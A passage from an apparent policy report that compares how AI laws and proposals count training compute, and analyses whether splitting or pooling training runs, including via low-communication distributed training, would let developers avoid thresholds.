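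The law applies from the moment a developer starts training, if the developer intends to use enough compute. Its stricter duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply to large frontier developers, which are those whose combined revenue with their affiliates (companies under common control) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large company therefore cannot avoid those duties by training through a subsidiary with little revenue of its own.

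SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a frontier model, but the report need not state the model's training compute. In practice, developers decide for themselves whether they are above the threshold. The legislature seems to have recognised this difficulty, because it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions and to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

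New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses nearly the same definitions. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, counts later training in the same way, and adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

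Before the amendment, the law also covered models distilled from frontier models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition does not mention distillation, which narrows the law in a way that matters for splitting. The amendment also changed the test for large developers. In the New York State Senate's text of the original version, a large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. That test added up spending across runs, whereas the present one is based only on revenue.

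Both state laws could still face federal challenges. According to a legal update on Mondaq, President Trump directed federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order did not itself repeal either law.

A federal law might count in much the same way. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July, again sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later training towards it. A large frontier developer under this bill must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, together with its affiliates, and had more than $50 million in revenue. The spending test would give regulators a second sign of a large run, because a developer who spread the work over many cloud accounts would still have to pay for all of them, and the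 payments would count towards the group's spending. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation.

### Counting by customer

Cloud companies know more about their customers than about the models those customers train. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) therefore proposed duties for American companies that rent out computing capacity. Its regulatory text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), would require these companies to verify customers' identities and report large training runs.

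The identity check would require a cloud company to collect and verify each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and other details before opening an account. The company would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25% of it. Accounts whose customers and beneficial owners are all American would be exempt.

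A cloud company would have to report any transaction it knew of with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model that might assist cyberattacks. It would have 15 days to send the department a report, which would include the estimated number of operations and the planned start and end dates.

If a foreign developer opened five accounts with the same cloud company through five subsidiaries, the ownership records would point to one person, and the company could add up their compute use. If each account were with a different company, each company would know the owner but see only a fifth of the run. The proposal did not require the companies to combine their usage figures, and it required them to protect identity records from third parties except where sharing was lawful.

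It is less clear whether a fifth of a run would have to be reported. The phrase "could result in the training" might well cover it, since the developer could not finish the model without that part. But the duty depends on what the cloud company knows, and splitting the run could leave each company unaware that it had anything to report, even if the rule still covered the transaction.

The proposal's definition of a transaction includes arrangements designed to circumvent a section that lets the department restrict particular foreign customers or countries, but it doesn't mention arrangements designed to stay below the technical conditions for a training report. Even if it did, the rule would depend on how reliably cloud companies could identify a customer who wanted to hide.

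The proposal's identity checks for foreign customers come from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. Its training reports, and the duty to make foreign resellers check identities, come from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump revoked the second order on 20 January 2025 but left the first in place. This removed the basis for the training reports, but the Commerce Department could still require identity checks. AGORA's copy from March 2025 lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

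Congress has approached rented chips through export controls, which have traditionally covered shipping chips abroad but not using them over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control foreign persons' remote access to restricted chips. The bill sets no FLOP threshold for customers. If the department required a licence above a certain amount of compute per customer, it would have to decide whether to count accounts under common control together.

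### Counting by cluster

Executive Order 14110 used all three units. Besides the reports on foreign customers, it required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a sufficiently large computing cluster to report its location and capacity.

The order defined such a cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision or 51,000 at 8-bit.

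This count does fall when an owner divides the chips. Two data centres with 60,000 H100s each would have a peak of about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second apiece at 16-bit precision, so neither would be a reportable cluster. Together, at 40% utilisation and with no losses from training across two sites, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 24 days. The developer would still have had to report the model, because the separate threshold for models applied to the run's total operations.

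The cluster condition could have weakened the reports on foreign customers more seriously. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order required those reports only for models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster meeting all three conditions above. If a foreign customer had split training between the two smaller data centres, the model would have fallen outside this interim definition and no report would have been required, even if one cloud company owned both centres and knew exactly what the customer was doing.

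The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets far lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The cluster rule supports the ban because a cluster small enough to go unregistered would train slowly. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second and would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

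Twenty such groups could do it in three months if they worked as efficiently as one cluster. But the draft treaty treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place or are networked to perform work together. The twenty groups would then form a cluster of 320 chips, which their owner would have to register, and the run would reach the limit for banned training regardless. Separate buildings meant separate clusters under Executive Order 14110, but under the draft treaty they would mainly make the chips harder to find, and would slow training somewhat.

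### Who is responsible for a pooled run

Counting by model also partly solves the pooling problem, since the total does not depend on how many companies contributed. If ten companies each supply 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to one run, the model has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the European threshold, but there must still be someone who can be held legally responsible.

When several organisations develop a model for a consortium and the consortium puts it on the market, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though in some cases the provider may be the consortium itself. A company that orders a model from a contractor and markets it is also the provider, even if the contractor did all the training. These rules work best when one body plans the run and releases the model, because that body can find out how much compute was used in total. None of the Commission's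 examples covers a group with no coordinator whose members each offer the finished model under their own names.

California's law is less clear. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the compute used to train it, but defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount. If two unrelated companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to the same run, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. Yet on a literal reading, neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. The provision on affiliates does not change this, because it combines only revenue and applies only to companies under common control. A court might treat the partnership as one person, but SB 53 does not itself define "person."

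The amended RAISE Act defines a person to include partnerships, joint ventures, syndicates and any "group of persons acting in concert", so the two companies would probably count as one person in New York, with a combined total above the threshold. The same words could cover a developer and nominally separate companies that helped it divide a training run.

The draft treaty would require member states to enforce the limits on their own territory. If the contributors to a pooled run were in different countries, each state might see only a small part of it, like each of the five cloud companies in the European example.

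### The instruments compared

The table shows whether dividing a training run among accounts or sites changes the amount of compute the law counts. A "no" means the duty still applies, though a regulator might not notice a breach.

| Instrument | Unit counted | Who measures | Does splitting lower the count? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Model: 10^25 FLOP | Provider | No, though distillation and small changes by independent companies can | In force; Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
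| California SB 53 | Model: 10^26 operations | Developer | No, but responsibility for pooled runs is unclear | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Model: 10^26 operations | Developer | No | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Model: 10^26 operations; also the group's revenue and spending | Developer | No | Federal bill from July 2026 |
| US cloud customer proposal | Transaction with a foreign customer | Cloud company | Unclear; it may keep each company from knowing about the whole run | Proposed in January 2024; basis for training reports revoked in January 2025 |
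| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign person's access to restricted chips | Depends on later rules | No amount set | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110, models | Model: 10^26 operations | Developer | No | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Cluster: 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | Yes, if the chips are in separate data centres | Revoked in January 2025 |
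| Draft treaty, training ban | Training run: 10^24 FLOP | Member states | No | Researchers' proposal |
| Draft treaty, registration | Cluster: more than 16 H100-equivalents | Member states | No, if the chips are networked to work together | Researchers' proposal |

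## Applying the theorems to compute limits

An attacker on a consensus network wants a large share of the total, while a developer facing a per-account compute limit wants a large total that looks small in every account. Maleki and colleagues do not discuss AI training, so applying their categories to compute limits, and working out when splitting would be worthwhile, requires inference from their definitions and from published cost figures. The calculations below are illustrations, not measurements.

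### Why a step invites splitting

Suppose a developer divides a run among n accounts, which record x₁ to xₙ FLOP. The value of the model depends on the sum of these amounts, less anything lost through the division. A per-account duty depends on each amount separately. If θ is the threshold and F the cost of complying, the duty on an account that records x FLOP is a step function:

D(x) = 0 if x ≤ θ, and D(x) = F if x > θ

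A run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds a threshold of 10^26, so a developer that uses one account incurs the cost F. If the developer splits the run evenly across four accounts, each uses 8.75 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer incurs no cost, although the model is the same.

Maleki and colleagues describe a similar case in online governance, where votes are proportional to stake but each account may submit only a limited number of proposals. A member who spreads their stake over ten accounts keeps the same number of votes but can submit ten times as many proposals. They attribute this to stake being reusable, but the fact that accounts are easy to open is enough to explain it, since the member would gain the extra proposals even if the stake expired after a week.

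The step can also reward merging. Two separate projects of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP each cost 2F in two accounts and only F in one. A duty that rewards neither splitting nor merging must satisfy

D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y)

for all amounts x and y. This is Cauchy's functional equation. Applying it repeatedly gives D(mx) = m·D(x) for any whole number m. It follows that D(x/m) = D(x)/m, and so D(q) = q·D(1) for every positive fraction q.

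For the remaining real numbers, the equation alone allows some wildly irregular solutions, so the proof needs a regularity condition. It is enough that the duty is never negative. D then cannot fall as x rises, because D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y) ≥ D(x). Since every x lies between fractions as close to it as one likes, D(x) must equal c·x for some constant c ≥ 0. (FLOP come in whole numbers, for which D(m) = m·D(1) follows at once. The condition matters only for someone who treats compute as continuous.)

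Economists have studied the same incentives in income tax. Ju and Moreno-Ternero (2009), in *Progressive and Merging-proof Taxation*, consider rules that divide a fixed tax bill among a group. A rule is merging-proof if two people cannot lower their joint tax by combining their incomes, and splitting-proof if one person cannot lower their tax by dividing their income in two. The paper assumes that small changes in income or revenue never make the tax jump, and that when some people pay their share and leave, everyone else's tax stays the same. Under these assumptions, a rule is merging-proof exactly when the tax on a combined income is at least the sum of the taxes on its parts.

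They also define a stronger property, under which a group cannot gain by shifting its income onto several of its members. Among rules that meet the second assumption, only the flat tax has this property. Progressive taxes are merging-proof under both assumptions, but they can reward splitting. The levelling tax, for example, takes everything above a certain income and nothing below it. If that cutoff stayed fixed, a person who could pose as two taxpayers would keep twice as much. A compute rule that charged only for FLOP above θ would reward splitting in the same way, even though the charge would not jump at θ.

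A proportional duty would have to be something like a fee per FLOP. At $2 million per 10^26 FLOP, the fee would be two cents per 10^18 FLOP. But a developer cannot carry out a thousandth of a safety evaluation, and regulators set thresholds so that small developers owe nothing.

The practical alternative is to keep the step but apply it to the total compute of all the accounts used to train one model, as the European and American laws on developers do. This creates what Kwon and colleagues call a Sybil cost. If four owners each train a separate model using one account with 8.75 × 10^25 FLOP, they owe nothing, but if one owner uses all four accounts to train a single model, that owner owes F.

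This argument relies only on how the duty is structured. It would hold whether the cost of compute grew quickly, slowly or not at all over time, so it does not depend on the 2026 theorem.

### Chips, rented hours and completed operations

The theorem on parallelizable resources may still apply to the cost of the compute itself, depending on what the developer pays for.

| Property | Owned chips | Rented chip-hours | Completed FLOP |
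|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible | Yes, down to the smallest useful cluster | Yes, with the same limit | Yes, wherever the developer saves the weights |
| Additive | In sequence, yes; in parallel between sites, only partly | As for owned chips | As for owned chips |
| Reusable | Yes, for some years | No | No, although the trained weights last |
| Transferable | Yes, by sale or lease | Yes, where the provider allows it | Only in the form of weights |
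| Stock or flow | Stock | Flow | Flow |
| Counterpart in proof-of-work | Mining hardware | Energy | Guesses already made |

Owned chips fit the theorem best. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, and their owner can use them again the next year. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes a price that works out at about $50,000 per H100, including servers and networking. The 10,000 chips would cost about $504 million. That is $404 million per 10^26 FLOP if spread over one year's output, or $101 million if spread over four years, plus electricity.

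The saving comes from using the chips for longer. Opening more accounts does not increase it, and an owner who reports every run saves just as much. So even where the theorem applies, it does not explain why a developer would split a run.

Rented hours are used up, like the energy in proof-of-work. A developer who needs 10^26 FLOP this year and another 10^26 next year has to pay twice, so the cost grows in proportion to use and the theorem does not cover it. The theorem does not cover the FLOP themselves either, because repeating a computation means performing its operations again.

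Training differs from mining in one respect that helps a developer who splits. A miner's failed guess doesn't change the next guess's chance of success. In training, the weights carry forward the effect of all the earlier operations, and they are easy to copy and move.

Sequential splitting preserves divisibility and additivity because four stages of 8.75 × 10^25 FLOP, each starting from the previous weights, amount to the same training as one run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes sequential splitting as the most straightforward and economical form of evasion, because it changes the logistics but hardly changes the technical work.

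Parallel splitting between sites weakens both properties. In the simplest form, every site must hold a complete copy of the model, so the memory a copy needs sets a minimum size for each part, much like an activation threshold. The sites must also combine their updates over links far slower than those inside a data centre. If they do this less often or compress the updates, each FLOP improves the model less. Rahman represents this reduction by an efficiency factor e between 0 and 1, so that parts performing X FLOP in total produce a model as good as one trained with e·X FLOP in a single cluster.

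Maleki and colleagues assume that coordination costs grow more slowly than sT, the amount of influence multiplied by the number of periods. A developer who rents chips and loses a tenth of every hour to poor coordination violates this assumption, because the loss grows in proportion to the hours. A developer who owns its chips can make up for the same loss by buying more chips once, so the purchase cost still satisfies the assumption, but the electricity bill does not.

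### Other differences from a consensus network

A miner with 10 of the 100 units of computing power in a network has a 10% chance of adding the next block, which falls to 5% if the others add 100 units. Honest participants can therefore weaken an attacker by adding computing power. In contrast, a training run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP produces an equally capable model however much compute other developers use, although competition may reduce what the model earns.

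A training run also ends, whereas the theorem describes what happens as the number of periods grows without limit. Rahman uses a formula in which the longest sensible run lasts 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I) years, where the terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. If a run lasts longer, a developer who starts later with better chips and methods, or more money, will overtake it. The limit is about four and a half months at recent growth rates, and would be about two years under a strict international agreement that slowed all three. Over such short periods, the actual prices matter more than how costs scale in the long term.

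The networks can also check the resource they depend on. Anyone can verify a Bitcoin block with a quick calculation, and Ethereum's public ledger records every stake. No such record exists for training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that large training runs are hard to distinguish from other AI work at the chip level because both consist of basic arithmetic. It proposes that data centre operators show that most of their chip time went to permitted work, so that the remainder is too small for a forbidden run.

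The underlying cause of this difficulty is that proof-of-work shows a miner has done at least a certain amount of work, while a compute limit requires evidence that a developer has done no more than a certain amount. A puzzle solution cannot provide that evidence because it cannot show that the solver's other machines were idle. Miners are also eager to show their work, whereas a developer near the limit has every reason to underreport it.

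*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) reports that there is no standard method for counting compute, so even an honest developer may be unsure what to include. It criticises the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving out repeated computation and abandoned branches of training, and treats this omission as a loophole. If a quarter of the FLOP in a run of 1.2 × 10^26 went into abandoned branches, the run would count as only 9 × 10^25 under those guidelines, even if the developer had not split it.

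Another difference favours the regulator. Miners can guess independently under any number of names without communicating, but the parts of a training run must exchange weights or updates, which creates traffic that a provider could notice. The amount of traffic depends on the training method and is one of the main uncertainties about detection.

The other advantage is the ability to check identities. Douceur's negative result assumes that no central authority vouches for identities, and the theorem of Maleki and colleagues assumes that none controls admission. But cloud providers can ask customers for documents, and states can search company registers, follow payments and compel witnesses. They only have to discover that several accounts served the same run. Shell companies can make this difficult, but it is a much narrower task than giving every person exactly one identity, as Douceur's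 certifying authority would. States can also punish a developer they catch, which the cost function C(s,T) does not include.

### When splitting pays

The incentive to split comes down to a comparison of two bills. A developer who trains openly pays the price of the run, B, and the cost of compliance, F. A developer who splits the run pays B/e for the additional compute needed to train an equally good model. The developer also pays k for each of n accounts, and a penalty P with probability p. Subtracting B from both sides shows that splitting is cheaper when

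n·k + (1/e − 1)·B + p·P < F

This inequality follows from the definitions and is not a published result. It assumes that the developer cares only about expected cost and would train an equally good model either way. P includes all the developer's losses from detection, such as having to comply after all. If the law counts compute by account, splitting is legal and p·P is zero. Where the law counts it by model, as in California, the duty remains and p is the chance that somebody discovers the breach.

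For the example of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, let B be $500 million, which corresponds to about $2.03 per H100-hour at 40% utilisation. With e = 0.9, the efficiency loss is

(1/0.9 − 1) × $500 million ≈ $56 million

The developer now has to perform 3.89 × 10^26 FLOP, or 9.7 × 10^25 per account, which is still just under the threshold. If e fell below 0.875, four accounts would no longer be enough.

| Efficiency e | FLOP needed | Accounts needed | Cost of the lost efficiency |
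|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 × 10^26 | 4 | $0 |
| 0.99 | 3.54 × 10^26 | 4 | $5 million |
| 0.95 | 3.68 × 10^26 | 4 | $26 million |
| 0.9 | 3.89 × 10^26 | 4 | $56 million |
| 0.8 | 4.38 × 10^26 | 5 | $125 million |
| 0.6 | 5.83 × 10^26 | 6 | $333 million |

The price may be somewhat high. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of a training run at California's threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars. At $80 million per 10^26 FLOP, B would be $280 million and the loss at e = 0.9 would be $31 million.

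### What compliance costs

Published estimates of F are far smaller. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed one, based on the European Parliament's draft of the Act, the strictest version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it estimates about €644,000 for internal evaluations, €410,000 for external ones and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total of €1.4 million is 0.07% of what the model would cost to develop. The analysis assumes that five additional staff on San Francisco salaries would work on the internal evaluations for a little over five months.

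A requirement only to report would cost less. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, cites an official estimate of 333 hours of work for a proposed federal reporting rule. Its author distrusted such estimates and asked several chatbots to answer as compliance officers. Their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. At $200 an hour, even the highest comes to only $228,000.

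No comparable official figure seems to exist for the European rules now in force. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, the code of practice for general-purpose models calls for a "significant investment of time and resources" but does not estimate the cost of compliance. The article cites a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that is for high-risk AI systems, a different category under the Act.

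There are reasons to expect the additional cost to stay low. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the American state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror existing industry practice. A company that already evaluates its models and publishes the results pays only for what the law requires beyond that. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision, which would lower F further.

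With F at $1.5 million, a little above The Future Society's estimate, parallel splitting at e = 0.9 costs about 37 times as much as it saves. Even if accounts were free and nobody checked, e would have to exceed 0.997 for splitting to save money. Complying is therefore cheaper for a developer who objects only to the paperwork.

Sequential splitting looks better, because e is close to 1. If each account costs $50,000 to set up, the four accounts cost $200,000, and under a rule that really counted by account the developer would save $1.3 million. But this is only 0.26% of the price of the run, and small losses could cancel it. With 100,000 H100s the run takes about 102 days. Losing a day of paid chip time at each of three handovers would cost about $15 million. Even if the accounts were free, each handover would have to take less than about two and a half hours for the developer to break even.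 Losing a volume discount of 1% by spreading the work over several providers would cost $5 million.

If the handovers really were free, whether sequential splitting pays would depend heavily on the penalty. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Suppose a developer who is caught pays $1 million for a single violation and then has to comply as well, making P $2.5 million. Sequential splitting would pay if the chance of detection was below 52%. With a repeat penalty of $3 million, the limit would be 29%. The European maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion and would lower the limit to about 0.4%.

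The state fines look low by this measure, though a developer might commit several violations in one run and would also risk its reputation. F may also be larger than the published figures, which cover staff and evaluators but not the cost of a late release. If compliance delayed a model by a month and the model earned $100 million a month, F would be more than $100 million and parallel splitting at e = 0.9 could save money. Having to wait for approval could easily cause such a delay, but having to report or publish documents need not.

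### Thresholds and caps

A cap changes the right-hand side of the inequality completely. A developer who obeys it gives up the run, so F becomes the profit lost by not training the model. Let V be what the model would earn and W the profit from the best model the developer could lawfully train instead. Then

F = V − B − W

Suppose the model would earn $3 billion and the best lawful alternative would yield a profit of $1 billion. With B still at $500 million, F is $1.5 billion, a thousand times the compliance cost used above. The $56 million loss from parallel splitting is now minor. Without penalties, and ignoring the cost of the accounts, splitting would pay at any efficiency above 0.25. Rahman similarly concludes that training spread over many small sites is "economically unpalatable" at present but might become worthwhile if regulation blocked the ordinary route.

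Licences fall between reporting duties and caps. If a regulator refuses one application in ten, a developer who applies loses a tenth of that $1.5 billion on average. This adds $150 million to F, which is more than the efficiency loss at e = 0.9. The incentive to split therefore depends less on whether a law calls its number a threshold or a cap than on how likely the law is to stop or delay the run.

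Under a cap, deterrence has to come mainly from detection and punishment. In the example, parallel splitting at e = 0.9 leaves an advantage of about $1.44 billion. To remove it, the penalty P would have to exceed $14.4 billion with a 10% chance of detection, or $2.9 billion with a 50% chance. If a state could seize the model before it earned anything, P would include the full $3 billion, and a 48% chance of detection would be enough even without a fine.

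That chance depends partly on the developer's choices. Rahman points out that a longer operation gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to expose it, while a faster one needs more chips and sites, which makes it easier to notice. Suppose the chance of discovery is 2% each month. A single cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 34 months for the whole run, so the total chance of discovery would be about 49%. Four such clusters in parallel, at e = 0.9, would finish in a little over nine months, with a 17% chance of discovery. But if the 2% applies to each site separately, the chance in the parallel case rises to 53%. Splitting the run across parallel clusters therefore reduces the risk only if the extra sites don't make the operation much easier to discover.

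The chance of detection also depends on who controls the machines. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) distinguishes cloud tenants, who control only the software they run, from operators, who own or run the hardware. Against tenants, the defence relies on every provider recognising training on its own chips. If tenants can pass training off as other work, the regulator will have nothing to add up, and p could be close to zero. Operators are in theory harder to monitor, since no independent host stands between them and the regulator. They are also the ones who benefit from reusable chips, so a cap that lasted for years would give them the lowest cost per run and possibly the lowest chance of detection.

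### The same test for pooling

Pooling changes the left-hand side instead. Suppose four independent companies each contribute a quarter of the 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP run. At e = 0.9, each records 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP and can report that figure truthfully. Any identity check would correctly find four different owners.

Whether pooling saves the companies money depends on what they would otherwise have done. If they could have rented one large cluster together, the test is the same as for splitting. Training at four sites costs each company about $14 million more than its share of the single cluster, while avoiding a reporting duty saves it a quarter of F, or $375,000. They would therefore do better to rent together and report.

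But suppose each company already owns its chips, and the four sites are too far apart to form one cluster. The companies would then bear the efficiency loss whether or not they reported the run, so it appears on both sides and cancels out. They already have their own accounts or data centres, which brings n·k close to zero as well. What remains is

p·P < F

where P and F are totals for the whole group. Inefficient training still makes pooling less attractive as a way to build a model. It no longer discourages a group that has decided to pool from ignoring the duty, as it does a single developer with a choice between one cluster and four accounts.

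Pooling also avoids some checks designed for splitting. Seferis and Fist propose a detection method that starts from one customer's identity and adds up that customer's compute. For each of the four companies, the total would be below 10^26. To detect pooling, a regulator would have to add up compute across customers whose machines exchange data, then tell a joint training run from ordinary business between them.

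Kwon and colleagues handle a similar problem in mining pools by crediting all of a pool's computing power to its operator and none to the members who supply the machines. A compute rule can do the same by counting the whole training run against a coordinator, as the European Commission's guidelines usually do. Members then cannot avoid the duty by pointing to their own small shares, as long as there is a coordinator to hold responsible.

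A pool is more likely to be exposed than a single developer because people at several independent companies know about the run. If each company has a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of exposure is about 19% with four members and 40% with ten. Members may also quarrel over who owns the model. A pool has little to gain by taking these risks to avoid a reporting duty. But each of the four companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars by obeying a cap, and none would have to lie about its own compute to get around it.

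## Experiments in training on separated machines

The cost of parallel splitting depends largely on how much efficiency a run loses when its machines are far apart. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, suggested that developers could avoid a threshold by splitting a run into three or four pieces, or perhaps millions. At the time, nobody knew whether a large run could span data centres with different owners, how many sites it could use, how far apart they could be, or whether their chips could differ. Experiments have since settled much of this, but mostly for models far smaller than those the thresholds target.

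### Why ordinary training needs fast links

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates a gradient, which indicates how to correct each parameter. In data-parallel training, every group of machines holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same correction, so the copies stay identical.

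A gradient contains one number per parameter, so each exchange is about as large as the model itself. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per number, and counting both sending and receiving, each site would have to move

2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 ≈ 4.3 × 10^13 bits

at every step. That takes about eight days at 60 megabits per second, a typical upload speed for a home connection. With about 235,000 steps, the whole run would take some 5,000 years.

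Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that links between servers in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes per second, roughly a thousand times as much as the internet connections the team wanted to use. Signals between those servers arrive within microseconds, whereas a round trip over the internet takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

Ordinary data-parallel training is also vulnerable to hardware failures. No copy of the model can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one, so one broken chip can stop thousands. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. It could restart from a saved checkpoint each time, but a run on strangers' computers would lose machines far more often.

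### DiLoCo and its successors

Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, in 2023. Each site trains alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. One round works like this:

1. All M sites start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site m trains for H steps on its own part of the data and arrives at new weights, θₘ.
3. Each site computes the change in its weights, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
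4. The sites average their changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M)/M.
5. An outer optimiser, a rule for updating the shared weights, applies Δ to θ. All sites start the next round from the result.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The decreases are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting 0.08 from the starting weight gives 0.92, the same as averaging the two sites' weights. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also adds momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds. This optimiser produced much better models than plain averaging.

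Exchanging changes once every H steps cuts traffic by a factor of H. In the 2023 experiments, H could be as high as 500 with only a small loss in performance. Some loss is expected because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman compares the copies to walkers descending two parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill in between.

The efficiency loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI infers from the DiLoCo scaling laws published by Charles and colleagues in 2025 that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, an efficiency e of about 0.67. Making up that loss for the $500 million run in the earlier cost comparison would take another $250 million of compute, far more than any published estimate of compliance costs. The loss shrinks as models grow, however, so it might be smaller for a frontier model divided among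 eight sites.

Basic DiLoCo still needs a lot of bandwidth for short periods, because every site sends all its changes at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different times. Sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps later. They also round each transmitted number to 4 bits. According to Epoch AI, these techniques together reduce the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data-parallel training.

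Fast sites still had to wait for slow ones until Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let each site train at its own pace in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects fragments from the sites that are ready and waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data since their last update. A site that fails can rejoin later.

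The Google team compared eight groups of chips trained in this way with ordinary data-parallel training. With 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, the model trained in this way averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, while the ordinary method's model averaged 70.1 and 58.7. Results were also close for models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. In another experiment, the team mixed two types of Google chips, with the slowest groups running 18% behind the fastest. The model scored about as well as one trained with every group waiting for the others.

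These results look better than the 1.5-fold loss implied by the scaling laws. The newer method synchronises each fragment every 24 steps and combines the changes differently, which may explain part of the improvement. Average test scores also might not reveal a moderate loss of effective compute. The 5-billion-parameter run used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so it provides little direct evidence about frontier models.

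### Runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1 (2024), from the company Prime Intellect, was an early test of DiLoCo across several continents. Up to 14 approved participants, each with eight H100s, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. They synchronised after every 100 steps, or about 38 minutes of training, and rounded the weight changes they shared to 8 bits. At the run's peak size, synchronising took about 8.3 minutes, so the chips spent around 82% of the time computing.

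Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. This comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 used. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and trained for 30 steps per round.

The participants compressed their changes by dividing them into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sending only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Participants stored what they had not sent and added most of it to the next round's changes. Because they also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than they would have in ordinary data-parallel training at 32 bits.

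Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication per round, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. They give connection speeds of at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, which are hard to reconcile with 70 seconds of communication. Even after compression, one participant's update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 145 seconds to upload at that speed. Downloading 19 other updates would take about ten minutes. If none of this overlapped with training, the chips would have computed for less than 70% of the time. The connections may have been faster than stated, or the participants may have had to transfer less than this calculation assumes.

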